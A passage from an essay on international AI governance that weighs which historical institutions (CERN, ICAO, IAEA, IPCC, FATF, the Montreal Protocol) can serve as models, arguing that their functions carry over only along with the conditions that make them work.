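A case can also reveal a mechanism that people can test elsewhere. We can calculate when a trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's should work, and the shipping convention MARPOL relies on a similar incentive, so the evidence for the mechanism no longer comes from Montreal alone. The order of events within a case is evidence too. Rhode Island ratified the Constitution so soon after the Senate voted to cut off its trade that the threat almost certainly played a part.

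Old treaties are also a good source of clauses, because drafters can analyze a clause without knowing how often similar treaties succeed. Comparing MacAskill's draft treaty with Intelsat's voting rule shows the gap in the draft, and that gap would be a flaw even if Intelsat had collapsed in its first year.

### Copying a form without its conditions

A precedent must fit AI much more closely to justify copying a whole institution. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), a United Nations University working paper, argues that no existing institution can be "copy-pasted" for AI. One problem it describes is "model mismatch". Governments founded CERN because none of them could pursue advanced nuclear physics alone, and it never stopped anyone else from building a particle accelerator. A "CERN for AI" that held a monopoly on dangerous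 research would have little in common with CERN. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) mainly sets rules for certifying and operating aircraft, whereas much of the danger from AI can arise during research.

What a founding can prove also depends on when it happened. The political scientist Julia Morse writes in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) that the number of treaty-based international organisations grew from 66 in 1945 to 313 by the end of the Cold War. Since then governments have preferred informal bodies, whose number has more than doubled to nearly 150. ICAO and the IAEA both date from the earlier period, so their success is weaker evidence of how easily governments could agree on a similar treaty today.

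Microsoft's collection grew out of a workshop with experts on aviation, nuclear power, climate science, particle physics and finance. The company came away thinking that the question "should be less about which institutional analogy is most apt" and more about which functions AI needs. It names four: watching for global dangers, setting common standards, building scientific agreement, and widening access to the technology. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, also starts from functions and assigns them to four possible bodies, which could be new or existing.

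Hausenloy and Dennis agree about combining institutional models but are more cautious about the UN. They think it lacks the expertise and speed to regulate frontier AI and should concentrate on shared norms. They see a scientific panel like the IPCC as the most promising first step, and the UN has since created one. Microsoft goes further in some ways, suggesting that governments require notice of highly capable AI models and license the data centres that train them. It also prefers a web of institutions to one central agency. That would suit a company that wants to avoid a powerful regulator, though many of the independent researchers in Hatz's review reach a similar view.

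Borrowing a function doesn't fully solve the problem, because functions depend on conditions as well:

| Function | Model | What makes it work there | In AI today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | IAEA | A treaty tells most members what they may not do | No treaty limits frontier AI |
| Peer review and public lists | Financial Action Task Force | Countries need access to foreign banks | Little would put pressure on the United States or China |
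| Safety standards | ICAO | Countries can refuse flights from unsafe jurisdictions | Countries can restrict paid services, but not models that people have already downloaded |
| Scientific assessment | IPCC | Climate research is mostly public | Companies keep much of their research secret |
| Shared research | CERN | No member could afford the work alone | The largest companies can still pay for their own training runs |

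Scientific assessment would be the easiest to set up, because a panel can begin with published research and ask for more. Standards could follow where governments control access to their markets. Inspection has to wait for a treaty, or at least a binding rule, because inspectors would otherwise have nothing to check.
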